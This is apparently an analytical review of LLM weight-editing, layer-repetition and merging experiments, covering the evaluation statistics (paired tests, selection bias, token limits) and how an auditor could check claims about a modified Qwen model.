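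The token limit also affects the comparison. With thinking off, the unedited model scored only 30.0% at 8,000 tokens. In Syed's run with thinking on, the edited model scored lower, at 27.5%, even with a limit of 16,000. A higher limit can't reduce the number of answers finished in time, so the unedited model should score at least 30.0% at 16,000 too. On these figures, the edited model outscores it only at some limit above 16,000, though the two runs used different harnesses.

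Jonathan Coletti, who made an independent replication, tested both models in both modes. Novaknown gives these MATH-500 scores:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited model | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The edit raised the score by 42.8 points with thinking on and lowered it by 2.2 points with thinking off. Given the sampling error, the plausible range for the second change is −4.3 to −0.1 points (95% confidence interval). With thinking off, the edited model also scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval. Thinking is off by default, so someone who downloads the edited weights and doesn't turn it on gets no improvement and possibly slightly worse results.

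Other evidence for the loss is mixed. Syed, who calls the original model with thinking off "the fair baseline", also found a lower MATH-500 score after the edit, 37.2% against 41.0%. If the edit made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Both tests used the same 500 problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate problems. On GSM8K, Syed found a gain of 1.8 points, whereas Coletti found a loss.

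For a user who can choose the mode, the relevant comparison is between each model's better score, which is 45.8% for the original with thinking off and 50.2% for the edited model with thinking on. That is a gain of 4.4 points, about a tenth of the gain in thinking mode. A drawback is that half of the edited model's answers in Syed's run took more than about 23,000 tokens.

The gain may be larger on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, the edited model scored 67.1% with thinking on in the original experiment, while Syed measured 55.5% for the original model with thinking off. On IFEval, the corresponding scores are 62.3% and 52.1%, the latter reported by Qwen. These scores come from different harnesses, so a paired test could give quite different results.

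### The settings and the authors' reply

The original experiment followed some of Qwen's recommendations for text and departed from others:

| | Original experiment | Qwen's advice, thinking on | Qwen's advice, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Presence penalty | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Token limit | 32,768 | 32,768; 81,920 for competition problems | 32,768; 81,920 for competition problems |

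Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 in thinking mode only for images and precise coding. The choice was not unusual, however, because Qwen used the same temperature, top-p and presence penalty for most of its own image benchmarks in thinking mode, including some on mathematics.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, lowering the temperature reduced the unedited model's score by ten points, while lowering the token limit barely changed it. Turning thinking off had by far the largest effect.

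Takehi and colleagues reply in their FAQ that it is reasonable to test a setting in which the model loops. They accept that the original model scores higher with thinking off, but say that switching modes "does not fix the weights". Novaknown objects that they turned on the mode Qwen warns against and then used it as the baseline for their fix.

Both descriptions are accurate. The critics showed that most of the 40-point gain disappears when the original model runs in its default mode, so the gain doesn't measure added mathematical ability. Takehi and colleagues showed that when a user turns thinking back on, the original model loops again and the edited model usually doesn't, so the edit does something that turning thinking off can't.

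The goal given to the editor also explains why the edit helps only one mode. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's Claude as the editor, prints the task instructions, which describe the model as one "used as a reasoning model, in the thinking mode of its chat template". An editor following those instructions has no reason to protect performance with thinking off.

Repairing thinking mode is useful only if the model can do something in that mode that it can't do with thinking off, and this model probably can. Syed's combination of Astra's edit with a half-strength gradient edit scored 62.2%, about ten points above the highest score in the GitHub user's run with thinking off. Because that result depended on gradient training, it is stronger evidence for repairing thinking mode in general than for Astra's edit in particular.

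### Splitting a score into finishing and accuracy

A single score hides whether a model fails by running out of tokens or by giving wrong answers. Let f be the share of answers that finish, a the share of finished answers that are right, and b the share of unfinished answers that the grader accepts anyway. Then:

score = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Strict counting accepts only finished answers, so b is zero and the score is simply f × a. Here are some strict MATH-500 scores at 32,768 tokens (the split for the original model is approximate):

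| Model and mode | Finished | Right among finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking on | 7% | 98.6% | 7% |
| Original, thinking off | 99.7% | 44.1% | 44.0% |
| Astra's edit, thinking on | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% |
| Syed's 1,398-weight edit, thinking on | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Astra's edit plus Syed's half-strength edit, thinking on | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Syed's small edit and Astra's edit score within seven points of each other but lose marks for different reasons. Astra's model loses most of its marks by not finishing, so a higher limit might help it. A higher limit would do little for Syed's model, which usually finishes but gets almost half of those answers wrong.

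The same split can divide a gain into a part from finishing, which is the change in f times the average of the two values of a, and a part from accuracy, which is the change in a times the average of the two values of f. For Astra's edit, f rises by 60.8 points and a averages 87.7%, so finishing adds 53.3 points. Because a falls by 21.8 points and f averages 37.4%, accuracy subtracts 8.2 points. The net gain under strict counting is about 45 points.

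The loss of 8.2 points could arise even if the edit left the model's reasoning unchanged, because the edited model may finish harder problems. Suppose a test has ten easy problems and 90 hard ones, and that a model gets all the easy problems it finishes right, but only 70% of the hard ones it finishes. The original finishes seven easy problems and no hard ones, so it scores 7 out of 100 and all its finished answers are right. The edited model finishes all ten easy problems and 60 hard ones. It gets 10 + 42 = 52 right, which is 74% of the answers it finished. Accuracy among finished answers has dropped by 26 points, although the model is as good as before at each kind of problem. To find out whether reasoning got worse, a tester should compare the models only on problems that both finish.

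Astra's less successful edits support the view that a model scores higher because it finishes more of its answers. According to Novaknown, the version made with 10 forward passes finished 12.8% of its answers and scored 12.3%, while the version made with 25 finished 13.6% and scored 14.1%. The version made with 50 passes was the only one that finished most of its answers and the only one that scored much higher.

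The grader must have accepted some answers from texts that ran out of tokens, because the score was 14.1% although only 13.6% of answers finished. The same is true of the published baseline, which scored 7.9% with 7.0% of answers finished. The effect is small here, but it was 3.6 points for Astra's final edit in Syed's run.

A model can lose a correct result through a formatting error as well as by running out of tokens. Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the same Qwen model. Sato compared four edited versions with the original on 50 problems, using three random seeds, for 600 pairs of answers. When formatting errors were ignored, the number of correct answers rose from 64 to 100.

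In 64 of the pairs, only the edited model was right. In 36 of these, the original had computed the correct value but failed to submit it as its final answer. In another 13, the edited model corrected the computation. Most of the improvement therefore came from submitting answers the original could already compute, but some came from better calculations. The edits also did harm. The total rose by only 36, so there must have been 28 pairs in which only the original was right.

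### The paired test

Two models rarely score exactly the same, so a tester needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. Fan and colleagues use a standard paired calculation. Both models answer the same m problems, several times each. For problem i, let dᵢ be the edited model's share of right answers minus the original's. The estimated gain δ and its standard error SE are:

δ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

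SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically move if the tester drew a different sample of problems. Here is an example with five problems and four answers to each:

| Problem | Original, right out of 4 | Edited, right out of 4 | dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.25 |

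The differences add up to 1, so δ = 1/5, a gain of 20 points (from 50% to 70%). The squared distances from 0.2 add up to 0.425, so SE = √(0.425/20) = 0.146, or 14.6 points. A rough 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −9 to 49 points, so this test can't show whether the edit helped. If the same pattern held over 500 problems, the standard error would shrink to 1.3 points and the interval would run from 17.4 to 22.6 points.

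Pairing makes the estimate more precise because it removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems. If the two models had answered separate sets of five problems with the same spread of results, the standard error would have been 22.9 points instead of 14.6.

The number of problems usually matters more than the number of answers. Sato's 600 pairs, for example, come from 50 problems, so m is 50. Treating them as 600 independent results would make the standard error too small if some problems suit the edited model better than others.

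Coletti's interval implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the loss of 2.2 points is only just distinguishable from zero. The estimated gain of 4.4 points between the two models' better modes may be even less precise, since different modes are likely to succeed on different problems. If each model answered each of the 500 problems once, and exactly one of the two was right on 30% of the problems, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the interval would run from about −0.4 to 9.2. Several answers to each problem would narrow the interval somewhat.

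### Choosing the best of many variants

Anyone who tries many edits and reports only the best score will tend to overstate that edit's quality. Suppose someone tries 20 edits that have no effect on a model with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each edit on a fresh batch of 100 problems. Each score has a standard error of five points. On average, the highest of 20 such scores is about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best edit will score about 59%. On new problems it will score about 50%, because its high score was due to chance.

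The loosest rule in *Self-WSP* requires a net gain of only one answer over two batches and no net loss on either, so useless edits can easily pass. Suppose a useless edit changes the grade of ten questions in each batch, with gains and losses equally likely. It has about a 33% chance of passing. If an editor tries 12 such edits, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%.

The remedy is to choose the edit using one set of problems and measure its effect on another. In *Self-WSP*, the researchers score the model on separate validation questions after each round and never show the editor the result. They run the final test on problems that were not used in the search. Barry likewise tuned his linear program on 128 problems that he left out of his reported results.

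An edit's gain can be much smaller on problems that weren't used to select it. The first edit that Fan and colleagues' model submitted raised the score by 7.3 points on the problems the model had used to find and test it, and by 1.1 points on new ones. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because the new test also allowed four times as many tokens per answer.

Syed chose the combined edit's strength from three options using MATH-500, so that set was no longer held out, and the edit's score of 62.2% on it is probably a little too high. The effect should be small compared with the edit's 10.1-point gain over Astra's edit alone. When three variants are equally good, the highest of their scores exceeds the true value by about 0.85 standard errors on average, which is about 1.4 points here.

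Testing on held-out problems doesn't correct for a weak baseline. Astra had no access to MATH-500, so the jump to 48.1% didn't come from selecting a lucky edit. A thousand new problems in thinking mode would probably show a similar jump, but the original model would still do much better with thinking off.

### What an auditor should compare

An auditor checking a claim about a modified model should first run the original and modified models under the settings used for the claim, to see whether the result holds up. The auditor should then run both at the developer's recommended settings, in every mode the model offers. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the second comparison showed that the edit helps in one mode but not in the other.

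The auditor should then compare the models, each at the best settings found for it. The recommended settings may not be the best ones. For this model, Qwen suggests adjusting the presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce repetition, but warns that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. Searching for good settings is also a selection among variants, so both models should get the same number of trials, since more trials give a model more chances to score well by luck. The trials should use problems that aren't in the final test.

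A tester can score a model at several token limits from a single run, because a limit doesn't affect the tokens that come before it. The tester generates long answers once and counts how many were finished and correct by 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Syed checked this shortcut against direct runs, and the scores agreed within 1.1 points. It doesn't apply if the prompt or the software gives the model its token limit. The auditor should also report the average length of an answer, since a model that needs twice as many tokens costs more to run. In Syed's test, Astra's edit averaged 21,966 tokens per answer and the combined edit averaged 11,523.

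Comparing an edit with a random one shows whether the effect comes from the specific change or whether any disturbance would produce it. The random edit should alter the same matrices by a similar amount, and several random edits are better than one because their effects vary. Astra ran a control of this kind, and its random direction had little effect.

Syed used a different control, training randomly chosen weights instead of those with the largest gradients. At a 4,096-token limit, training 1,398 random weights raised the score only from 15.4% to 16.3%, while training the same number of gradient-chosen weights raised it to 42.9%. With 139,750 weights, the random choice scored 43.4%, about the same as the gradient-based choice. The choice of weights matters for a small trained edit, but a large one can stop the loops almost regardless of which weights are trained. Without the control, someone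 might conclude that the larger edit had located the fault.

Finally, the auditor should test abilities that the edit was not meant to change, again with thinking on and off. Syed's largest gradient edit raised GSM8K scores in thinking mode from 13.6% to 56.1%, but with thinking off it lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 34.1% to 29.3%. The drop was not statistically significant, but with so few problems a real loss of that size could easily go undetected. Syed would have needed nearly twice as many problems for the same drop to be significant at the usual 5% level.

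It is better to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and then check whether the confidence interval excludes a larger one. If an auditor would accept a loss of up to three points on MATH-500 with thinking off, Coletti's result does not show that Astra's edit meets that limit, because the interval extends to a loss of 4.3 points.

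## Running some layers more than once

Layer repetition runs a block of the model's layers, then runs the same block again on its own output before continuing, without changing any weights. Most transformers can run this way, but it's less clear why it should help, since in training each layer only received the output of the layer before it.

David Noel Ng built the best-known example, RYS-XLarge (RYS stands for "Repeat Your Self"), in mid-2024. Ng didn't explain the method until March 2026, in the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy*.

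### Repeating seven layers of Qwen2-72B

Ng describes each variant by two numbers, i and j. The model runs from layer 0 to layer j − 1, jumps back to layer i and continues to the end, so layers i to j − 1 run twice. In a model with nine layers, (2, 5) gives the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8.

RYS-XLarge uses (45, 52) on the 80-layer Qwen2-72B architecture. It runs layers 0 to 51 and then layers 45 to 79, for a total of 87. The published file stores an exact second copy of the seven repeated layers, which raises the number of stored weights from 72 billion to about 78 billion.

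The idea came partly from Goliath-120b, a 2023 model that a Hugging Face user built by stacking alternating layers of two Llama 2 models. Goliath fed the output of a later layer into an earlier one in some places, and the model still worked. Ng guessed that early layers translate text into an internal format, late layers translate it back, and the layers between them do the reasoning and can still work when rearranged.

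To find the best block, Ng tried all of them. An 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 possible blocks, which makes 3,241 variants counting the original. Running every variant on the leaderboard's six benchmarks would have taken years, so Ng used two probes that needed only a few tokens per answer. One had 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. The other came from EQ-Bench, where the model reads a social situation and predicts how strongly a person would feel certain emotions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

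The arithmetic probe gave partial credit. If the right answer is 4302459 and the model writes 430245, the scoring program adds a zero to match the lengths, gives the result a nearly perfect score, and multiplies that score by 6/7 for the missing digit. The answer scores about 0.86 instead of 0, which helps separate variants when there are only 16 questions.

The scan took days on two gaming graphics cards, and (45, 52) had the best combined result. Ng then repeated the same seven layers in a different checkpoint, calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, which the Hugging Face user MaziyarPanahi had fine-tuned from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The result is RYS-XLarge. Ng separately released a version made from the original Qwen2-72B.

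### The leaderboard scores

Ng submitted RYS-XLarge to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models that Hugging Face ran at the time, and it took first place. Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automatic update to the model's page, gives the scores after repetition. The scores before it come from MaziyarPanahi's *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b*, the page of the checkpoint that Ng modified:

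| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH, hardest level | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-PRO | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

Five of the six scores rose and IFEval fell, so accounts in which all six improved are wrong. Ng's post gives relative changes, which look larger than changes in points. Its 17.72% for MuSR is the same increase as the 3.57 points in the table.

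Ng chose the block without using any of the six benchmarks, so the gains don't come from picking the luckiest of 3,241 leaderboard scores. Token limits can't explain most of the gains either. On BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-PRO, the leaderboard's software compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers, so the model had no long answer to finish.

Still, the gains are small. The leaderboard's MATH test has 1,324 problems, so 2.94 points is 39 more correct answers. Without pairing the results by problem, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, though a paired test might be more conclusive.

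Ordinary fine-tuning can move individual scores just as much. MaziyarPanahi also released calme-2.2-qwen2-72b, made by the same process with some different settings and longer training. It scored 5.13 points higher than calme-2.1 on MATH and 3.63 points lower on MuSR, but the differences largely cancelled out, and the two averages were 0.21 points apart. The 1.14-point rise in the average is therefore better evidence for RYS-XLarge than any single benchmark.

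### Which later models descend from it

Ng writes that the top four models on the leaderboard in early 2026 were all descendants of RYS-XLarge. The models' own pages confirm that two of them were. In *Calme-2 Models*, MaziyarPanahi describes calme-2.4-rys-78b as a fine-tune of RYS-XLarge. In *CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1*, dfurman describes fine-tuning calme-2.4-rys-78b on 1,500 further examples and notes that the resulting model led the leaderboard in October 2024.

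MaziyarPanahi gives a different origin for the top two models, *calme-3.2-instruct-78b* and *calme-3.1-instruct-78b*. According to their pages, each was made by merging Qwen2.5-72B with itself and then fine-tuning the result.

| Model | Leaderboard average, from Ng | Origin stated on its page |
|---|---|---|
| calme-3.2-instruct-78b | 52.08 | Qwen2.5-72B merged with itself, then fine-tuned |
| calme-3.1-instruct-78b | 51.29 | Qwen2.5-72B merged with itself, then fine-tuned |
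| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 51.23 | Fine-tuned from calme-2.4-rys-78b |
| calme-2.4-rys-78b | 50.77 | Fine-tuned from RYS-XLarge |

Merging a model with itself usually means stacking extra copies of its layers, and seven extra layers would give a size of 78 billion parameters. MaziyarPanahi may therefore have copied Ng's method, perhaps even repeating the same block of layers. But Qwen2.5-72B is a later model than Qwen2-72B and has different weights. If the stated origins are correct, the top two models use at most the method from RYS-XLarge and none of its weights.

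These later scores are also weak evidence about the effect of repeating layers. Fine-tuning raised the average from 44.75 for RYS-XLarge to 50.77 for calme-2.4-rys-78b, about five times the gain from repeating the layers. To find out whether the extra layers helped, someone would have to fine-tune the 80-layer model on the same data and compare the two.

### Why plain repetition overshoots

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain repetition with an idea from numerical analysis. A differential equation gives the rate F(x) at which a quantity x changes, and a computer can follow the change in small steps. The simplest way to do this is Euler's method:

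new x = x + h × F(x)

Here h is the length of the time step. A transformer layer has the same form because it adds its output to the vector it received. If F(x) is everything the layer adds, the layer is an Euler step with h = 1. The same holds for a block of several layers with output g(x), where F(x) = g(x) − x.

On this view, the block takes the residual stream from time 0 to time 1, and the layers after the block learned in training to work with the result at time 1. Running the block again takes another full step, to time 2, and gives those layers a vector they weren't trained on. Chen and colleagues instead divide the original step into K smaller ones, so that the vector still ends at time 1. Each small step is:

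x ← (1 − 1/K)x + (1/K)g(x)

Suppose, for example, that x is a single number starting at 8 and the block adds half of x's current value. One ordinary pass gives 12, and plain repetition gives 12 + 6 = 18. Damped repetition with K = 2 adds a quarter at each step, so x goes from 8 to 10 and then to 12.5. The exact solution of the differential equation at time 1 is about 13.2. The damped result is a little closer to this than the ordinary pass is, while plain repetition far overshoots it.

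However, a more accurate solution doesn't necessarily make a better model. The later layers learned to work with 12, the result of one large step, not with 13.2. In Chen and colleagues' own demonstration on a tiny network, damping prevented most of the error that repetition added, but the network was most accurate without repetition. Its error was 0.015 with no repetition, 2.88 with two plain passes and 0.36 with two damped passes. With eight passes, the error was 335 for plain passes and 1.04 for damped ones.

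In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues also mixed the damped result with the block's ordinary output, which keeps the vector even closer to the inputs the later layers were trained on.

### What damped repetition gains

The number of repeated layers matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues repeated blocks of different sizes in the middle of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with K = 2 and the damped update, and averaged the scores on 16 tasks:

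| Layers repeated | Change in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

Repeating four layers also worked better than repeating three on two of the other three models tested, but three worked better on the smallest, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Accuracy didn't keep rising with extra passes. The damped method stayed stable up to K = 24, while plain repetition lost 17.71 points by K = 6.

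The largest gains came on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.01 on GPQA, and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B gained 2.30 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the gain there is around four standard errors, even if the scores before and after the change are treated as independent. The GPQA gain is nine questions out of 448, which could easily be luck.

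Chen and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model and benchmark. They count 27 as gains of more than 0.3 points, 12 as neutral and six as losses. On many benchmarks, however, 0.3 points is well within sampling error. They say they used one recipe without tuning it for each case, but their main results show the best configuration for each model family. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reported GPQA gain came from an unusually early block.

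In a separate check on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the layers to repeat were chosen before any scores were seen, so the results could not influence the choice. All eight accuracy scores rose, by between 0.19 and 1.14 points. Each gain is too small to mean much on its own, but a rise in all eight suggests a real effect.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the model repeats a block of several layers, each router receives a slightly different vector on the second pass and may pick different experts. If they do, the second pass applies a different function from the first, and the small steps no longer refine the same calculation.

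Chen and colleagues therefore repeat each layer separately, running the first layer K times, then the second layer K times, and so on. The router chooses experts once per layer, and the same experts handle all K passes. On Moonlight-16B-A3B, repeating the whole block lowered GPQA by 2.00 points, while repeating each layer separately raised it by 0.90. On ARC-Challenge, the changes were −1.45 and +0.51. Qwen1.5-MoE showed the opposite pattern on OpenBookQA, gaining 1.00 point with the whole block repeated and losing 1.40 with each layer repeated separately.

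#### An independent test

Lys, Gripon and colleagues had tried a similar method three months earlier in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026). They first ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times without damping and tested every possible block on WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Every variant scored below the original model, and some did little better than guessing.

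They then averaged the result of each pass with earlier ones, which has a damping effect. With the best block, layers 10 to 13, WinoGrande rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, with an error of about 1.3 points on each score. They chose the block using this same benchmark, so even that small gain is probably an overestimate. They kept the same block for the other benchmarks, where the largest gain was on GSM8K, from 25.02% to 26.38%. This was the only gain in their results larger than the error on a single score. Llama 3 8B's scores rose on some benchmarks and fell on others.

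Lys and colleagues also replaced the effect of the extra passes with random noise of the same size. The noise usually did slightly worse than the damped passes, which is consistent with the passes having a small real benefit, but most of these differences are also within the error.

### Where the useful layers are

Experimenters disagree about which layers to repeat. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated single attention layers in four Pythia models with between 70 million and one billion weights. On ten reasoning tasks, running a layer in the first tenth of the model a second time raised scores by a relative average of 8.8%, which would take a score of 30% to about 32.6%. Repeating middle layers had mixed effects, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. Shorter trials on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave average gains of 8.4% and 6.8% from repeating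 the first layer. However, Ng found that repeating the very first layers of Qwen2-72B made its arithmetic worse.

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) proposes a way to predict which blocks of layers are good to repeat, using the model's internal values. The method takes a few minutes and doesn't require running a benchmark. It favours blocks where the change from layer to layer has just become steady, usually between 10% and 25% of the way through the model, and also picks out a second group near the end.

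| Experiment | Models | Position of the best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1B | First 10% |
| Panuganti | Nine models, 1.1B to 14B | 10–25%, with a second group near the end |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 and Llama 3, 2B to 9B | 40–60% |
| Chen and colleagues | Seven families, 0.6B to 30B | Usually centred at 45–60% |
| Ng | Qwen2-72B | 56–65% |

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement between results. Lys et al. and Chen et al. damped the repeated passes, while the others mostly didn't, and the tasks also differed. But if models had one easily located group of reasoning layers, the results should agree more than they do.

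Reports also disagree about how a model's size affects the result. Panuganti tested six models on 250 questions each and concluded that repetition helps models of up to three billion weights and harms those of seven billion or more. Ng reported that in smaller models no single block helped on every task when repeated, and suspected that the method worked on Qwen2-72B because the model was large.

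Panuganti's evidence for the size rule is weak. With 250 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points if the test isn't paired. The four Qwen2.5 models' scores changed by −1.6 to +4.8 points, and Mistral 7B's fell by 5.6. Only TinyLlama's rise from 16.4% to 26.4% is clearly larger than chance would explain. The unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.0%, while the 3B model scored 49.2% and the 7B model 50.4%. A small model rarely beats larger models in the same family by about ten points, so the scores may partly reflect answer formats or length limits.

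### Replications on small tests

Ng's post led several hobbyists to try the method on other models. One of the most striking results appeared on the forum Hacker News under the title *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* (2026). Its author repeated layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B, a coding model, and tested it on 50 problems from each of three benchmarks. The last column below treats the two scores as independent:

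| Test | Original | Repeated | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 0.22 | 0.76 | 6.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.7 |

For GSM8K, the standard error of the difference is √(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.64 × 0.36/50) = 0.098, so the gain of 0.16 is 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. Results for each problem could strengthen the evidence for a real gain by allowing a paired test. That test would put the gain at about three standard errors if the model with repeated layers solved eight new problems and lost none, but at 1.8 if it solved 14 new ones and lost six.

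The rise in logical deduction is far too large to be sampling noise, so repeating these layers clearly changed the model's performance on this test. The author picked the block after trying many, but even the best of 100 variants with no real effect would typically score only about 2.5 standard errors above the original.

It is less certain what repeating layers changed in the model. The problems ask for the order of five objects and offer five answers, so guessing would score 20%. The original model scored 22%, which is surprisingly poor for its size. It may have failed to reason, or reasoned correctly but given its answer in a form the grader didn't accept. Counting the unfinished and unreadable answers would help settle this. The author later ran a wider set of tests and reported that the GSM8K score improved strongly while other scores fell a little.

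A similar experiment on Qwen3.5-9B shows how misleading such a result can be. A hobbyist repeated the first four layers and tested the original and modified models with a limit of 512 to 1,024 tokens per answer. The score for writing code rose from 7% to 79%, for resisting made-up facts from 54% to 96%, and for reasoning from 29% to 88%.

The original model was thinking before it answered. It often used more than 500 tokens this way, reached the limit and returned nothing, which the grader marked as wrong. The repeated version had stopped writing out its thinking and answered in 50 to 200 tokens. When the hobbyist raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for both, the results changed completely:

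| | Code | Resisting made-up facts | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 100% | 73.3% |
| First four layers repeated | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80.0% |

The scores are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that each test had five questions. If so, the overall gain is one question out of 15. Of the five other blocks tested at the higher limit, two matched the original's overall score and three scored far below it.

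This is the same mistake as judging the Astra edit only in thinking mode, but the cause is different. The Astra edit was meant to help the model finish, whereas repeating layers happened to stop a behavior that used up tokens. On ten further questions about false or confusing facts, the two versions gave the same right and wrong answers.

### Reasoning circuits or a second look

Ng explains the gains with what he calls circuits, groups of neighbouring layers that together perform one complete operation. In his view, repeating one layer is like repeating one step of a recipe and achieves little, while repeating the whole circuit lets the model refine its first result. Two observations led him to this view. Repeating a single middle layer almost always made Qwen2-72B worse. In a newer model, GLM-4.7, repeating blocks that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the blocks ended within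 a narrow range of layers, as if a shorter block left out part of the circuit and a longer one included part of the next.

Ng's follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), weakens the case. He scanned Qwen3.5-27B with the same kind of small probes and added a search over combinations of blocks. He then retested 397 of the best variants on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social situations. In the first scan, the best single-block result came from repeating layers 24 to 34, which gained 21.0 points on the two small probes combined. In the larger test, no variant of that size or smaller gained more than 12.9 points. Some of the drop probably comes from picking the best result out of thousands, and some from a different mix of questions.

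Repeating layer 33 alone gained 11.2 points in the larger test, 87% of the gain from the best eight-layer block. This counts against the theory that the layers only work as a complete sequence. In an earlier sweep on the 16-situation probe, repeating a single layer had never gained more than 1.3 points on emotional prediction, but in the larger test, repeating layer 33 gained 9.5 points on that measure. The difference shows how unreliable the small probe was, including as evidence that repeating single layers doesn't help.

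Panuganti also reports sharp boundaries between useful and harmful blocks, but the probe's percentages are all consistent with a test of 17 questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence of a boundary for reasoning is a drop from 100% to 94.1%, which would be one wrong answer on a test of that size.

The integration account fits more of the evidence. It predicts that plain repetition will usually hurt, that damping will reduce the harm and that long blocks will do worse than short ones. But it doesn't explain why plain repetition helped RYS-XLarge. It also implies that solving the differential equation more accurately should improve scores, yet none of the several more accurate methods Chen and colleagues tried reliably beat their simple one. The account may be better at explaining why damping is safe than why repetition helps.

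Both explanations assume that neighbouring layers use a similar internal format, and there is good evidence that they do. In his second post, Ng reported running English and Chinese versions of the same sentences through Qwen3.5-27B. In the middle layers, two sentences with the same meaning in different languages had more similar representations than two with different meanings in the same language. In the first and last layers, the language mattered more. A middle layer can therefore make some use of another middle layer's output, though this doesn't show that a second pass will improve that output.

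Training can remove the mismatch that repetition causes. Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, trained small eight-layer models to run their middle four layers twice. With the same training budget, a model trained only for repetition had about 0.9% better perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, than one trained in the ordinary way. But when it ran each layer only once, its perplexity was about 19% worse. Training a model to run both ways avoided most of this loss. These results support Ng's guess that the jump back to an earlier layer is the weak point of RYS-XLarge, and that fine-tuning could repair it.

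### The extra computation

Each repeated layer takes about as much computation as any other layer of the same kind. RYS-XLarge runs 87 layers instead of 80, so it needs nearly 9% more computation for every token. Its seven stored copies also take up about 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Software can avoid storing the copies by running the original layers twice, which leaves the weight files unchanged. The software still needs extra memory, because it has to keep separate attention data about earlier tokens for each pass through an attention layer.

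The smallest of Ng's variants of Qwen3.5-27B repeats one of the model's 64 layers, which adds 1.6% to the computation. Chen and colleagues' recipe runs four layers three times. That makes eight extra layer passes, or 22% more computation in a 36-layer model such as Qwen3-4B, which gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro at best. A user could instead use that extra computation to run a somewhat larger model or let the same model write longer answers, so a test of repetition should include both alternatives.

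## Merging the weights of several models

Merging the weights of several models combines the numbers at the same position in two or more weight files, unlike the layer stacking behind RYS-XLarge. The merged model usually has as many weights as each of its parents, so it takes no more compute to run than they do. Merging also takes little compute. The tutorial *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit* (2024) points out that the free program mergekit can merge models without a graphics processor.

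### Which checkpoints can be averaged

Two models trained separately may have similar neurons in a different order. Suppose a small network has two neurons with input weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a second network has the same neurons in reverse order. If each neuron's output weights move with it, the two networks give identical answers. But averaging them position by position produces two neurons that both have input weights (1, 1), and neither computes what either original did. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) explains that merging unrelated models therefore requires an extra step to match up their neurons.

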